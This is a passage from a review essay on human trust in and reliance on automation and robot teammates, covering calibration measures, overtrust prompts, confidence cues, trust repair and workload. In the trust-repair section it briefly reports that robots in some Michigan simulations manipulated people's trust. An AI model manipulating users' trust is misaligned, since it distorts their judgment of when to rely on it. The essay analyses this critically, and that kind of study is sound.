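| C | 70 | 65% | 90 | 75% |

Every worker trusts the reliable robot more and accepts more of its advice. But within each robot's figures, the correlation across the three workers is zero. Worker A might be cautious when rating trust on the slider, and Worker B might be experienced and prefer to decide alone. Combining the figures for both robots would give a correlation of about 0.30, entirely because of the difference between the robots.

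The second Michigan experiment had a similar result on average, with the same 24 students reporting more trust in the adaptive learner and accepting more of its recommendations. In the interim report on 12 students, Bhat and colleagues expected trust and agreements to correlate, but they report comparisons between versions of the robot, which can't show whether the students whose trust rose most also had the largest rise in agreement.

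Experiments that change the automation's reliability usually find that trust and reliance move in the same direction. Du and colleagues (2020, cited by Patton) found that trust, compliance with alerts and reliance on all-clears all increased with reliability. But Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when reliability increased.

The Michigan formula would give about this result if *q* stayed near 0.5, since acceptance would then rise half as fast as trust. But *q* should also rise with reliability, because a more accurate robot will agree more often with a competent person, and that would narrow the gap between the two rates. A point on a trust slider and a percentage point of acceptance are also different units, so "twice as fast" doesn't mean that people rely on a better robot half as much as they should.

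Following individuals over time can also give very different results from comparing them with one another. Patton lists three correlations across the 18 participants in Lee and Moray's early study, all of them negative. Yet Lee's 1992 models accounted for most of the variance in operators' use of automatic controllers. Those models included self-confidence and each operator's bias as well as trust, so the result doesn't measure the effect of trust alone. The bias term accounts for operators who simply prefer manual control, a preference that a correlation across people treats as noise.

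### Does trust cause the change in reliance?

Three studies in Patton's review found that trust mediates the effect of reliability on reliance, meaning that people trust more reliable automation more and therefore rely on it more. This can be true even if trust and reliance are only weakly correlated across people. When everyone in a study uses the same robot, differences in reliability can't contribute to the correlation, which then reflects only differences between the people.

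Mediation is hard to prove because the experimenters control reliability but not trust. Suppose a worker notices that the robot has been right about the last ten buildings. He then rates his trust higher and follows the robot's advice more often. His trust may have led him to follow the advice, or his belief about the robot's record may have caused both changes. A statistical analysis of the ratings and choices can't easily distinguish these explanations. A better test would change people's trust while keeping the advice the same.

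Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, tested something close to this. They told 200 people that a robot would decide where to send a drone and another 200 that a human player would, though the same software made the decisions in both groups. Participants first said which of two locations they would choose. They could then leave the decision to the robot or supposed human player, or give up three points to take control.

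People reported significantly more trust in the supposed human, but they didn't hand over control significantly more often. A small difference in behavior between the two groups could have gone undetected. Some people may also have delegated to a robot they doubted because taking control had a cost.

Xie and colleagues then tried to predict when people in the robot group would delegate. A model that used only overall trust did considerably worse than one that also included how capable and how risk-seeking people thought the drone was. Risk-seeking people were more willing to delegate to a drone they saw as risk-seeking, and risk-averse people were less willing. Trust still helped predict delegation after the researchers accounted for capability and risk. But a single trust rating didn't capture whether the drone's priorities matched the participant's, which is the same kind of match that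 mattered in the Michigan experiments.

A newer study found a much larger difference in trust and still no clear difference in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 prize from a real lottery between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human adviser. Their average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant.

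This is weaker evidence against a link between trust and accepting advice than it seems, because chatbots and human advisers gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for chatbots and £35.90 for people. The chatbots also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. If an adviser endorses someone's plan, that person can trust the adviser completely and still have nothing to change. Individual changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average donation.

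In another experiment, the source of the advice did seem to affect behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But the chatbots and human advisers wrote their own arguments, so the chatbots may have argued better.

Results about intentions, such as those from McGrath and colleagues' short trust scale, also don't establish whether people who report more trust accept more advice. People report both trust and intention in a questionnaire, often within a minute of each other, so the two are probably closer to each other than to behaviour. In the first Michigan experiment, people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner, yet they accepted about the same number of recommendations from both.

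### When people have little choice

Trust should have less effect on behaviour when people can't easily refuse the advice, for example because they have no better information. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's view that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping them.

Harder tasks can lower trust while raising reliance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how this could happen with a diagnostic aid. When the cases get harder, people feel less able to manage alone and depend more on the aid. But the aid also makes more mistakes on hard cases, and if people notice them, they trust it less. A study that mixed easy and hard cases could then find a correlation near zero between trust and reliance, even if trust affected reliance at each level of difficulty.

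In one study, trust did not reliably predict whose advice people followed, even when they had a second adviser to turn to. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, tested people who screened X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among those who did rely on advice, people who liked the aid more than the human shifted their reliance towards the aid during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to whose advice people followed.

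### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to work manually when it doesn't. Suppose one worker rates her trust in a robot at 60 and her confidence in her own judgment at 40, while another rates his trust at 80 and his confidence at 95. The second worker trusts the robot more, but he has less reason to follow its advice.

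Patton's own experiments support this. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they had more trust and less self-confidence. The same pattern appeared in a task where people had to detect hostile ships, although they gave their ratings only at the end, when they already knew how much they had used the automation. In a third experiment, changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence were related to how much people used the automation.

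Self-confidence could account for a good part of the low correlation between trust and reliance. Suppose reliance depended only on trust minus self-confidence, and that both varied equally from person to person. The correlation between trust and reliance would then be the square root of (1 − *c*) / 2, where *c* is the correlation between trust and self-confidence:

| Correlation between trust and self-confidence | Correlation between trust and reliance |
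|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |

Even in this idealised case, where trust and self-confidence together determine reliance completely, trust alone could be a mediocre predictor. People who mark every slider high would make it a worse one, because their habit raises the correlation between the two ratings. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the effect of that habit, which may be one reason the difference predicts reliance better than trust alone. However, if nothing else contributed, trust and self-confidence would have to be almost perfectly correlated to bring the correlation between trust and reliance down to 0.15.

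Self-confidence doesn't explain every change in reliance. In the colour-judging experiment by Holland and colleagues, self-confidence stayed at about 80 out of 100 while the switching rate changed, so neither trust nor the gap between trust and self-confidence could account for the change.

People can also misjudge their own ability. According to Patton, a 1995 study by Riley found that self-confidence influenced the use of automation but was a poor measure of how well people could do the task. Their accuracy without help did not correlate with how much they used the automation. Moray and colleagues found in 2000 that operators felt more self-confident if they had done a task by hand before trying it with automation. A worker who trains alone before using the robot might therefore reject more of its advice than one who trains with it from the start, even if both give it the same trust rating.

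## How can one tell whether trust is calibrated, and what improves it?

A worker who rejects much of a robot's advice may be undertrusting it, or may be better at the task than the robot. To find out which, a researcher has to compare the worker's trust or behaviour with how good the advice is. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found three methods of making this comparison. The most common was to compare people's trust in more and less reliable systems. Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability, and 18 papers measured how far people's reliance departed from an ideal.

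Trust ratings and reliability have different units, so subtracting reliability from the trust rating is not a meaningful measure of calibration, even though it looks simpler and the definition of calibrated trust seems to require it.

### The gap between a trust rating and reliability

If a robot is right 80% of the time and a worker sets the trust slider to 70, the 10-point gap could mean undertrust or just reflect how she uses the slider.

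Researchers can ask for a percentage instead. In 2012, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, had 65 engineering students work in a flight simulation. For 52 of them, an alarm signalled most engine faults but missed some. These students then estimated how reliable it was, from 0% to 100%:

| Alarm's reliability | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 68.75% | 66.8% |
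| 75% | 72.4% |
| 87.5% | 80.1% |
| 93.75% | 87.1% |

People's estimates for the two worse alarms were close to correct, but they underestimated the two better ones by about 7 points. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, since someone with the best alarm could guess at most 6 points too high but up to 94 points too low.

A worker's estimate of the percentage of the time a robot is right has the same unit as the robot's reliability, but it measures a belief about the robot, not trust in it. A worker may know that a robot is right 94% of the time and still be unwilling to risk their life on it. A single estimate for the whole mission also can't show whether the worker knows when the robot is likely to be wrong.

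A stricter test would have people state how likely each recommendation is to be right, as a percentage, before they learn the outcome. If a worker says she is 90% sure of each of 50 recommendations, about 45 should be right if her trust is calibrated. Researchers have long tested weather forecasters this way. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and found no such analysis.

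### Whether trust rises and falls with reliability

Comparing people's trust in two systems avoids the problem of units, because both ratings are on the same scale. But Wischnewski and colleagues point out that the comparison shows only whether people can tell the systems apart. Suppose people rate their trust in a robot that is right 80% of the time at 95, and their trust in one that is right 50% of the time at 75. They trust the better robot more, so they pass the test, but they may overtrust both.

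Wischnewski and colleagues prefer correlations because they link trust more directly to reliability. However, a correlation also ignores the level of trust. If a worker rates their trust in three robots at 30, 40 and 50, and the robots are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, the correlation is a perfect 1. It would still be 1 if the ratings were 80, 81 and 82, even though the worker would barely be distinguishing between the robots. Merritt and colleagues measured how much a person's trust changes with reliability, and they warn that people whose trust changes a lot may be overreacting.

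In the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, people generally passed this kind of test, trusting more reliable systems more. However, some studies found that people trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little, which fits the finding that people underestimate good alarms.

A system's history can also distort people's judgment of it. In one study, people thought a system whose reliability had dropped from 100% to 80% was less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout. The system that got worse had the better overall record, so a model that only counts successes and failures would predict the opposite.

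### Whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice

Researchers can observe what people do instead of asking for ratings. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual definitions, in which overreliance is following wrong advice and underreliance is not following right advice.

Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. There are only two options each time, so rejecting a wrong recommendation means making the right choice. Here are three ways of using the advice:

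| Strategy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Accept all 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Accept 80 selectively | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |

Two of these strategies have an acceptance rate of 80%, equal to the robot's reliability, but one gives 68 correct decisions and the other 92. Matching the acceptance rate to reliability is therefore not enough for good decisions.

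Accepting everything beats matching at random for any robot that is right more than half the time. If *r* is its reliability and *a* is the share of recommendations the person accepts at random, then:

share of correct decisions = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

When *r* is above 0.5, the result keeps rising until *a* reaches 1. So a person who can't tell good advice from bad, and has no better information of their own, should accept all of it.

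To reach 92, the worker needs a way to tell which advice is wrong. Suppose 80 of the buildings are dry and the robot is right in 76 of them, but the other 20 are full of steam and it is right in only 4 of those. A worker who knows that steam interferes with the gas sensor can accept the advice in dry buildings and do the opposite in steamy ones. This worker has what Lee and See call specific trust, and makes 12 more correct decisions than a worker who accepts all the advice.

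*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to distinguish between situations. This example includes both. The worker who accepts 80 recommendations at random follows the advice as often as the one who gets 92 right, so all 24 lost decisions come from failing to distinguish between situations. The worker who accepts everything loses 12 decisions by following the advice too often. The first worker would not do better if told to trust the robot less, but both would do better if told about the steam.

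### Probability matching

Many people seem to match their behaviour to reliability. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, and about 10% used an all-or-none strategy. Patton's account of decision aids would suggest far less matching.

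If the alarms are true 75% of the time, responding to 75% of them at random is right 62.5% of the time, while responding to all of them is right 75% of the time. But this comparison assumes that a false alarm is as bad as a missed danger. The students also had another task to do, so ignoring some alarms may have been a reasonable way to keep up with it.

Onnasch and colleagues contrast reliance that rises steadily with reliability, like Lee and See's diagonal, with relying fully on systems above some reliability threshold and not at all on those below it. Someone who knows only a system's reliability would do better with the all-or-none pattern.

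The researchers tracked the students' eyes to see how much they checked the engine gauges themselves. Students with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges about as much as those with no alarm, while those with the two most reliable alarms looked less. Onnasch and colleagues place the critical level of reliability between 68.75% and 75%. The pattern looks more like a threshold than a steady decline in checking as reliability rises, though with 13 people per group its shape is uncertain.

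### Counting only the cases where advice could matter

A person can accept wrong advice without being misled by it. Suppose a worker alone would judge 70 of 100 buildings correctly, a robot judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong about 6 buildings. If the worker sticks with the shared answer, those 6 cases count as overreliance under the usual definition, although the worker would have made the same mistakes alone.

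*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses two measures that avoid this by comparing people's decisions before and after the advice:

- **Correct reliance on the AI** is the share of cases where the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- **Correct self-reliance** is the share of cases where the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

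In the example, there are 24 buildings where only the robot is right and 14 where only the worker is. If the worker switches to the robot's answer at 18 of the 24 and keeps their own answer at 7 of the 14, the scores are 75% and 50%. Adding the 56 buildings where both are right gives 81 correct decisions. A worker who always switched would score 100% and 0%, and one who never switched would score the reverse, so researchers need both scores.

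Researchers disagree on what to call it when a person abandons a wrong answer for correct advice. Most would call it appropriate reliance, but the term is "beneficial over-reliance" in one scheme that the paper describes.

All these measures rely on hindsight, as does the Michigan researchers' test of a good recommendation, so accepting advice for good reasons still counts as overreliance if the advice turns out to be wrong. The measures also treat all errors as equally bad. When leaks are rare, most of a robot's gas warnings may be false. A worker who puts on the suit after every warning will then appear to overrely on the robot, even though this may be the right policy given the harm a leak could do.

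Measures of behaviour also can't show why someone accepted advice. Wischnewski and colleagues mention an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which people could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate images to an automated aid. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. A person who delegated 18 might have trusted the aid too much or just wanted less work.

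### When trust falls but reliance doesn't

Fike and colleagues conclude that a fall in reported trust often doesn't bring an equal change in reliance. Evidence about what happens after errors is limited, because only one of their six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced them. In that study, trust ratings fell modestly and reliance fell less. In another, which didn't involve errors, describing a decision as risky affected stated trust more than reliance. By contrast, Holland and colleagues found that use of the advice changed while trust ratings stayed flat.

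A mismatch like this doesn't prove that people are miscalibrated. Suppose a robot's reliability falls from 90% to 70%, and a worker is right 60% of the time alone. Her trust should fall, but she should still accept all of the robot's recommendations unless she can tell which ones are wrong. If she is right 85% of the time alone, she should stop using the robot after the same fall. In neither case should her reliance fall in proportion to her trust. Fike and colleagues ask whether reliance "proportionally tracked" performance, which may be the wrong standard for choices between two options.

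### Prompts when people rely too much

A remedy has to improve the match between trust and reliability, not just raise trust. A friendly voice or a good reputation may make people trust a robot more without making its advice any better. Wischnewski and colleagues call this unwarranted trust.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried to detect overtrust from people's choices and prompt them to reconsider. They count a person as overtrusting when two conditions hold:

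1. The person's trust in the system is higher than their confidence in themselves.
2. The person's actual chance of success is higher than the system's.

Undertrust is when both conditions are reversed. The researchers infer the first condition from whether the person chooses the system, so they don't have to compare a slider rating with a percentage. But this definition leaves out errors that don't affect the choice. For example, a worker who is right 60% of the time may believe that a robot is right 99% of the time when it is actually right 80% of the time. The worker would be correct to choose the robot, despite overestimating its accuracy.

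The participants flew a simulated drone over roads to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could inspect the image themselves or leave it to the drone. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm started and its reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drop, and participants had learned beforehand that people averaged about 75% accuracy.

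If someone chose the automatic inspection during the storm and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, the program showed or played a prompt. Four groups each had a different prompt, and a fifth had none. The table shows how often people inspected the road themselves, and how accurate all their inspections were in the later part of the storm, once prompts could appear:

| Prompt | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Accuracy, storm |
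|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people barely changed their behaviour, even though they could see the storm and the reliability indicator. All four prompted groups switched to manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than in good weather. The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. People who read it were also significantly better than the unprompted group at telling potholes from undamaged road.

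The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but they were about as large as one would expect from the changes in behaviour. Manual inspections in the storm were right about 86% of the time, so choosing them 63% of the time instead of 22% should raise accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The observed difference was 12 points.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone's trust changed, because participants didn't rate their trust. The written warning came close to telling people what to do, and they may simply have obeyed it. Okamura and Yamada also tested prompts only for overtrust, so it's unclear whether a similar message would persuade people to use a system they wrongly avoid. Of the 194 participants, 78 flew off course and inspected too few checkpoints, so the results cover only the 116 who coped with the controls.

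Outside a simulation, the program would also have to detect when the person is better than the machine. Okamura and Yamada knew this because they controlled the drone's reliability and designed the images to be easy enough for people. They suggest estimating a user's ability from practice runs.

### Showing confidence only when it helps

Showing how confident the system is in a recommendation can also help people judge it. People may stop noticing a confidence figure that is always on screen, as the unprompted drone pilots seem to have done, and a robot that announced its confidence before every recommendation would be tiresome. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, therefore built a program that shows the figure only when it is expected to improve the person's choice.

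Their participants had to read distorted letters in 60 images, either by themselves or by handing an image to an AI that was right half the time overall. It was much better at some styles of image than others. For each image, the program worked as follows:

1. It estimated the AI's chance of success.
2. It predicted how likely the person was to choose the AI if they saw the confidence figure, and how likely if they didn't.
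3. It compared both predictions with the AI's chance of success and showed the figure if that would bring the two close enough together.

For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The program predicted a 34.9% chance that the person would choose the AI without seeing the figure, and a 65.7% chance if they saw it. Showing the figure would cut the gap between the AI's chance of success and the person's chance of choosing it from about 50 points to 20, so the program showed it, and the person correctly chose the AI.

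To train the program, the researchers collected choices from 151 people who saw the figure on randomly chosen images, with the share ranging from 0% to 100%. Another 52 people worked with the trained program. The researchers scored how well people's use of the AI matched the images it could read. Scores fell as the figure appeared less often at random, but showing it less often had little effect when the program chose the moments.

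The program could also predict people's choices wrongly. One participant stopped using the AI after watching it fail three times in a row, but the program still predicted a 96% chance that they would choose the AI for the next suitable image. Fukuchi and Yamada think the program had learned to associate that image's blue background with high reliance and gave too little weight to the recent failures.

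The program's target is also questionable. For each image, the target is for the person's chance of relying on the AI to equal the AI's chance of success, which is called probability matching. If the AI has an 80% chance of success, the target is an 80% chance that the person relies on it. The best choice is always to rely on whichever of the two is more likely to succeed. The target probably did little harm in the experiment because the estimated chances of success were mostly close to 0% or 100%, where matching is almost the same as making the best choice.

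As Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge, the program also doesn't account for the person's own ability. People were right about 84% of the time when they read an image themselves. Handing the AI every image it can read saves effort, but the scores don't show whether the person and the AI together read more images correctly.

### Better self-assessment by the machine

A confidence figure helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time but estimated their confidence differently. One used the probability it had assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

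Each participant worked through 50 images with each classifier. The screen displayed the image and a message saying whether the classifier needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust. In the first round, with eight people, the averages were:

| Measure | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
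|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors that people let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with trained self-assessment. In a second round with eight other people, trust was about 52% higher, and overreliance and underreliance fell again.

These results show why the acceptance rate is a poor measure of calibration. Each classifier was wrong on 10 of the 50 images, so people let the ordinary one label about 35 images (71%) and the one with trained self-assessment about 38 (77%). These rates are similar, but people let through only half as many errors with the second. Those 2.4 fewer errors in 50 images account for the gain of about 5 percentage points in team accuracy, so that gain is not a separate finding.

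Participants trusted the classifier with trained self-assessment more, although both classifiers labelled with 80% accuracy. This can be consistent with calibrated trust, because participants also depended on the classifiers' requests for help, and the requests from the classifier with trained self-assessment were a more reliable guide to when to step in. A researcher who compared trust only with label accuracy would miss this difference.

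The experiment didn't test whether adapting to the person's trust helps. Both classifiers used people's behaviour in the first round and a prediction of their trust in the second to decide when to ask for help, so they differed only in the quality of their self-assessment.

The evidence also comes from just 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, the company that developed the system and has applied for a patent on it. They labelled clear pictures of things like cats and aeroplanes, so they could easily spot most of the errors themselves. A worker who can't see inside a building would depend much more on the robot's self-assessment, and Warmsley and colleagues note that no known method can guarantee that the self-assessment is accurate in unfamiliar situations.

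### Working on the same task

Working closely with a robot might also help people judge it. *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 80 people who searched a simulated disaster area with a virtual agent called RescueBot. In two of the four groups, the person and RescueBot worked separately. In the other two, they could clear obstacles and carry victims together, either as a faster option or because neither could do it alone.

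RescueBot gave three warnings about approaching rain. The first and third were right, but the second wrongly predicted light rain. After each spell of rain, it reported whether its advice had been right, and the participant rated their trust on a 5-point scale:

| Type of team | After right advice | After wrong advice | After right advice again | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, each able to do everything | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
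| Separate, with different jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Joint work optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Joint work required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust followed RescueBot's accuracy more closely in the teams that worked jointly. Accuracy here is the share of its warnings that had been right so far, which was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. Verhagen and colleagues take this as a sign of better calibration and suggest that joint work made relying on RescueBot feel riskier.

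Joint work seems to have made people react more strongly to the wrong warning. It can't have helped them notice the mistake, because RescueBot told every group about it. But a stronger reaction isn't necessarily a better one, and the correlation can't show whether the level of trust was right at any point. A single correct warning, for example, is too little evidence to justify the complete trust that an accuracy of 100% would imply.

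Verhagen and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how often people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, but with only three warnings, the experiment was unlikely to detect one. It also counted following the second warning as a mistake, even though RescueBot had been right the first time and participants had little reason to doubt it. A longer mission in which RescueBot was wrong in a recognisable kind of weather would show whether people who work jointly with it learn when to reject its advice.

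### Repairing trust or keeping it sufficient

After its wrong forecast, RescueBot explained the error and apologized. Trust partly recovered in all four groups, but only after another correct warning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the apology from that of the warning.

Other studies of trust repair have had conflicting results. Among those that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, one found that apologies worked better than denials, another that promises and explanations worked better than apologies, and two that apologies had no effect. Esterwood and Robert found that repair strategies made a robot seem more benevolent and honest but didn't change how capable people thought it was. This may be reasonable, since an apology doesn't make a faulty gas sensor more accurate. If an apology persuaded people to rely on the sensor again, it would make their calibration worse.

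Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that teams should keep trust sufficient for the task at hand, which they call trust satisficing, rather than only repair it after each failure. The trust a team needs can change even when the robot has not failed. A worker might let a robot map an empty building but want much more assurance before letting it choose between searching for a leak and helping an injured person.

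Their framework has three stages. Before a mission, the team learns what the robot can do and agrees when people will take control. During the mission, the system estimates trust from signs such as how often people step in, and compares it with the level the current task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can explain itself, or a person can take over some of its work, which lowers the trust the team needs. If trust is too high, the robot can warn people about its limits. After the mission, the team reviews what happened and adjusts how the system estimates trust.

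The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't always require changing how much the worker trusts the robot. If a robot is right 70% of the time and a task requires 95%, persuading the worker to trust it more would be dangerous, and repairing trust after a failure would only restore confidence in an inadequate robot. Handing the decision to the worker solves the problem without changing trust, as long as the worker has the ability and time to make it well.

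The main difficulty is measuring trust during a mission. Webb and Hunt suggest watching how closely people and robots coordinate their movements. In an experiment with 22 people and two robots, they and their colleagues found that this coordination correlated with changes in trust, measured by questionnaires before and after the mission. But people might move in step with a robot because a corridor is narrow, or stay away from one they trust because it needs no supervision. Webb and Hunt say these measures need more research.

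Nobody has yet tested the whole framework against only repairing trust after failures, and it doesn't specify how to determine how much trust is enough. If the system sets that level by what the mission needs, it could push people to trust a robot more than its reliability warrants. The framework allows for reducing excessive trust, but a robot that both estimates people's trust and tries to raise it could manipulate them, as happened in some of the Michigan team's simulations. It would be safer to let the robot raise trust only by performing better or giving accurate information about its performance, and to hand over control whenever that isn't enough.

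## Does trusting the robot lighten the workload?

Warnings and confidence figures can help people judge a robot's advice, but they also give them more to read and think about. Trust might save some of that effort. A rescue worker who trusts the scouting robot can act on its report and turn to the radio, while one who doubts it may stop to check each building. People who trust a robot more might therefore report less workload.

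There are at least three ways such a link could arise:

- **Trust reduces workload.** People who trust the robot check it less, which saves them effort.
- **Workload increases reliance.** People who are struggling to keep up accept the robot's help, whether or not they trust it.
- **A better robot improves both.** A robot that suits the person makes the work easier and also earns more trust.

If trust itself reduces workload, designers could make the job easier by adding a reassuring message. But if people trust the robot and find the work easier only because the robot works well, the message would raise trust without reducing workload.

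### Watching the robot less

People who trust automation more seem to look at it somewhat less. Patton averages three correlations between trust and eye movements towards the automation and gets −0.31, which means trust accounts for about 10% of the variation in how much people look at the automation, compared with about 2% of the variation in how much they rely on it. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

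There is little evidence for this. One of the three correlations, −0.41, comes from Muir and Moray's six participants. The other two, −0.25 and −0.27, come from the same 35 people in a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues. With 35 people, correlations at least that strong would occur more than one time in ten even if trust and looking were unrelated.

Patton also left out a study of 45 people by Pak and colleagues, in which people who trusted the aid more tended to check it more (a correlation of +0.35). Participants checked by clicking to see more information before deciding whether to accept the advice, which Patton argues takes much more effort than a glance. That is a fair reason to separate clicks from glances when studying eye movements, but effortful checking should add the most to workload, so the study is relevant here. Including it weakens the average correlation to −0.14, or close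 to zero if larger studies are given more weight.

In the NASA-backed paper *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at the automation less often when they trusted its performance more. Trust based on how the automation works, or on why its designers built it, was not linked to how often people looked. This makes sense if people look mainly to catch failures, since a worker can approve of the robot's purpose and still expect it to miss leaks.

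Looking less doesn't necessarily reduce workload, because people may spend the attention they save on something else. Patton describes two operators who have the same automation and a second task. The one who trusts the automation can concentrate on the second task. The one who distrusts it but has to depend on it anyway may feel stressed, keep checking it and do the second task worse. This is a plausible account of how trust could lighten the workload, but Patton offers it as an argument, not a finding.

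People also look at automation less when they are busier. In a 2017 experiment by Zhang and Yang, people spent less time looking at the automated task as their task load rose, although their trust didn't change. Karpinsky and colleagues found in 2018 that people under a higher workload both looked at the automated task less and trusted the automation less. Treating less looking as a sign of more trust would have led to the wrong conclusion in that study.

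### Relying on the robot because the task is hard

According to Patton, most experiments with aids that are always present find that people depend on them more as tasks get harder, though a few find the opposite. To tell whether trust plays a part, a study has to change the workload and measure both trust and reliance or monitoring. Patton found four that did so, and dropped one because its harder condition turned out not to be harder. The other three disagree:

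| Study | Trust under higher load | Use of the advice | Looking at or checking the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and colleagues (2019) | Higher | People followed more alerts, but accepted all-clears most under low load | No difference |
| Zhang and Yang (2017) | No change | No change | Less |
| Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) | Lower | Not given in the review | Less |

Two of the three studies made a second task harder, and the third made the automated task itself harder. Patton's own experiments suggest this difference matters.

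In the simulated warehouse, 150 students had to dispatch trucks as soon as they were full while also matching four-letter package codes. They could turn on an aid that signaled when a truck was full and was right on 13 of 15 trials. In the harder version, the package codes looked alike, and matching accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. The average workload rating rose from 3.33 to 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the share of students who turned on the aid did not differ significantly between the harder version (60%) and the easier one (55%).

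The aid helped only with the trucks, so people may not have seen harder package codes as a reason to use it. Their confidence in doing the truck task alone didn't change significantly either, even though they dispatched fewer trucks on time.

The order of training had a clearer effect. People who first did the task without the aid later turned it on 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who started with it. If working alone had mainly made people more self-confident, they should have used the aid less. Trust and self-confidence were about the same in both groups. Patton suggests that people who had already struggled alone could see more clearly how much the aid helped.

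### When the automated task itself gets harder

Patton's other two experiments varied the difficulty of the task that the aid helped with. People steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which other ship was hunting or shadowing them. The aid highlighted ships it classed as hostile.

In the first of these experiments, 50 people used the aid on 52% of trials with 5 other ships and 63% of trials with 20. Use did not differ significantly across all four difficulty levels. A separate comparison of the easiest and hardest levels did find a significant difference (p = 0.03), but this is weak evidence because Patton chose the pair most likely to differ. The aid also became less accurate as ships were added, highlighting the hostile one 89% of the time with 5 ships and 62% with 20. It still raised people's accuracy by 18 percentage points with 5 ships and 19 with 20.

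The last experiment, with 86 people, used a wider range of difficulty and had a much clearer result:

| Measure | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived difficulty (1–5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Workload rating (1–5) | 2.59 | 3.15 | 3.23 |
| Trust in the aid (1–5) | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Self-confidence (1–5) | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| Trials with the aid turned on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

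When the number of ships increased from 2 to 15, participants' use of the aid rose by 33 percentage points while their trust in it hardly changed. This is good evidence that people can rely on automation more without trusting it more. But participants' self-confidence fell by almost one point, so they may have used the aid more because they doubted themselves rather than because they felt overloaded.

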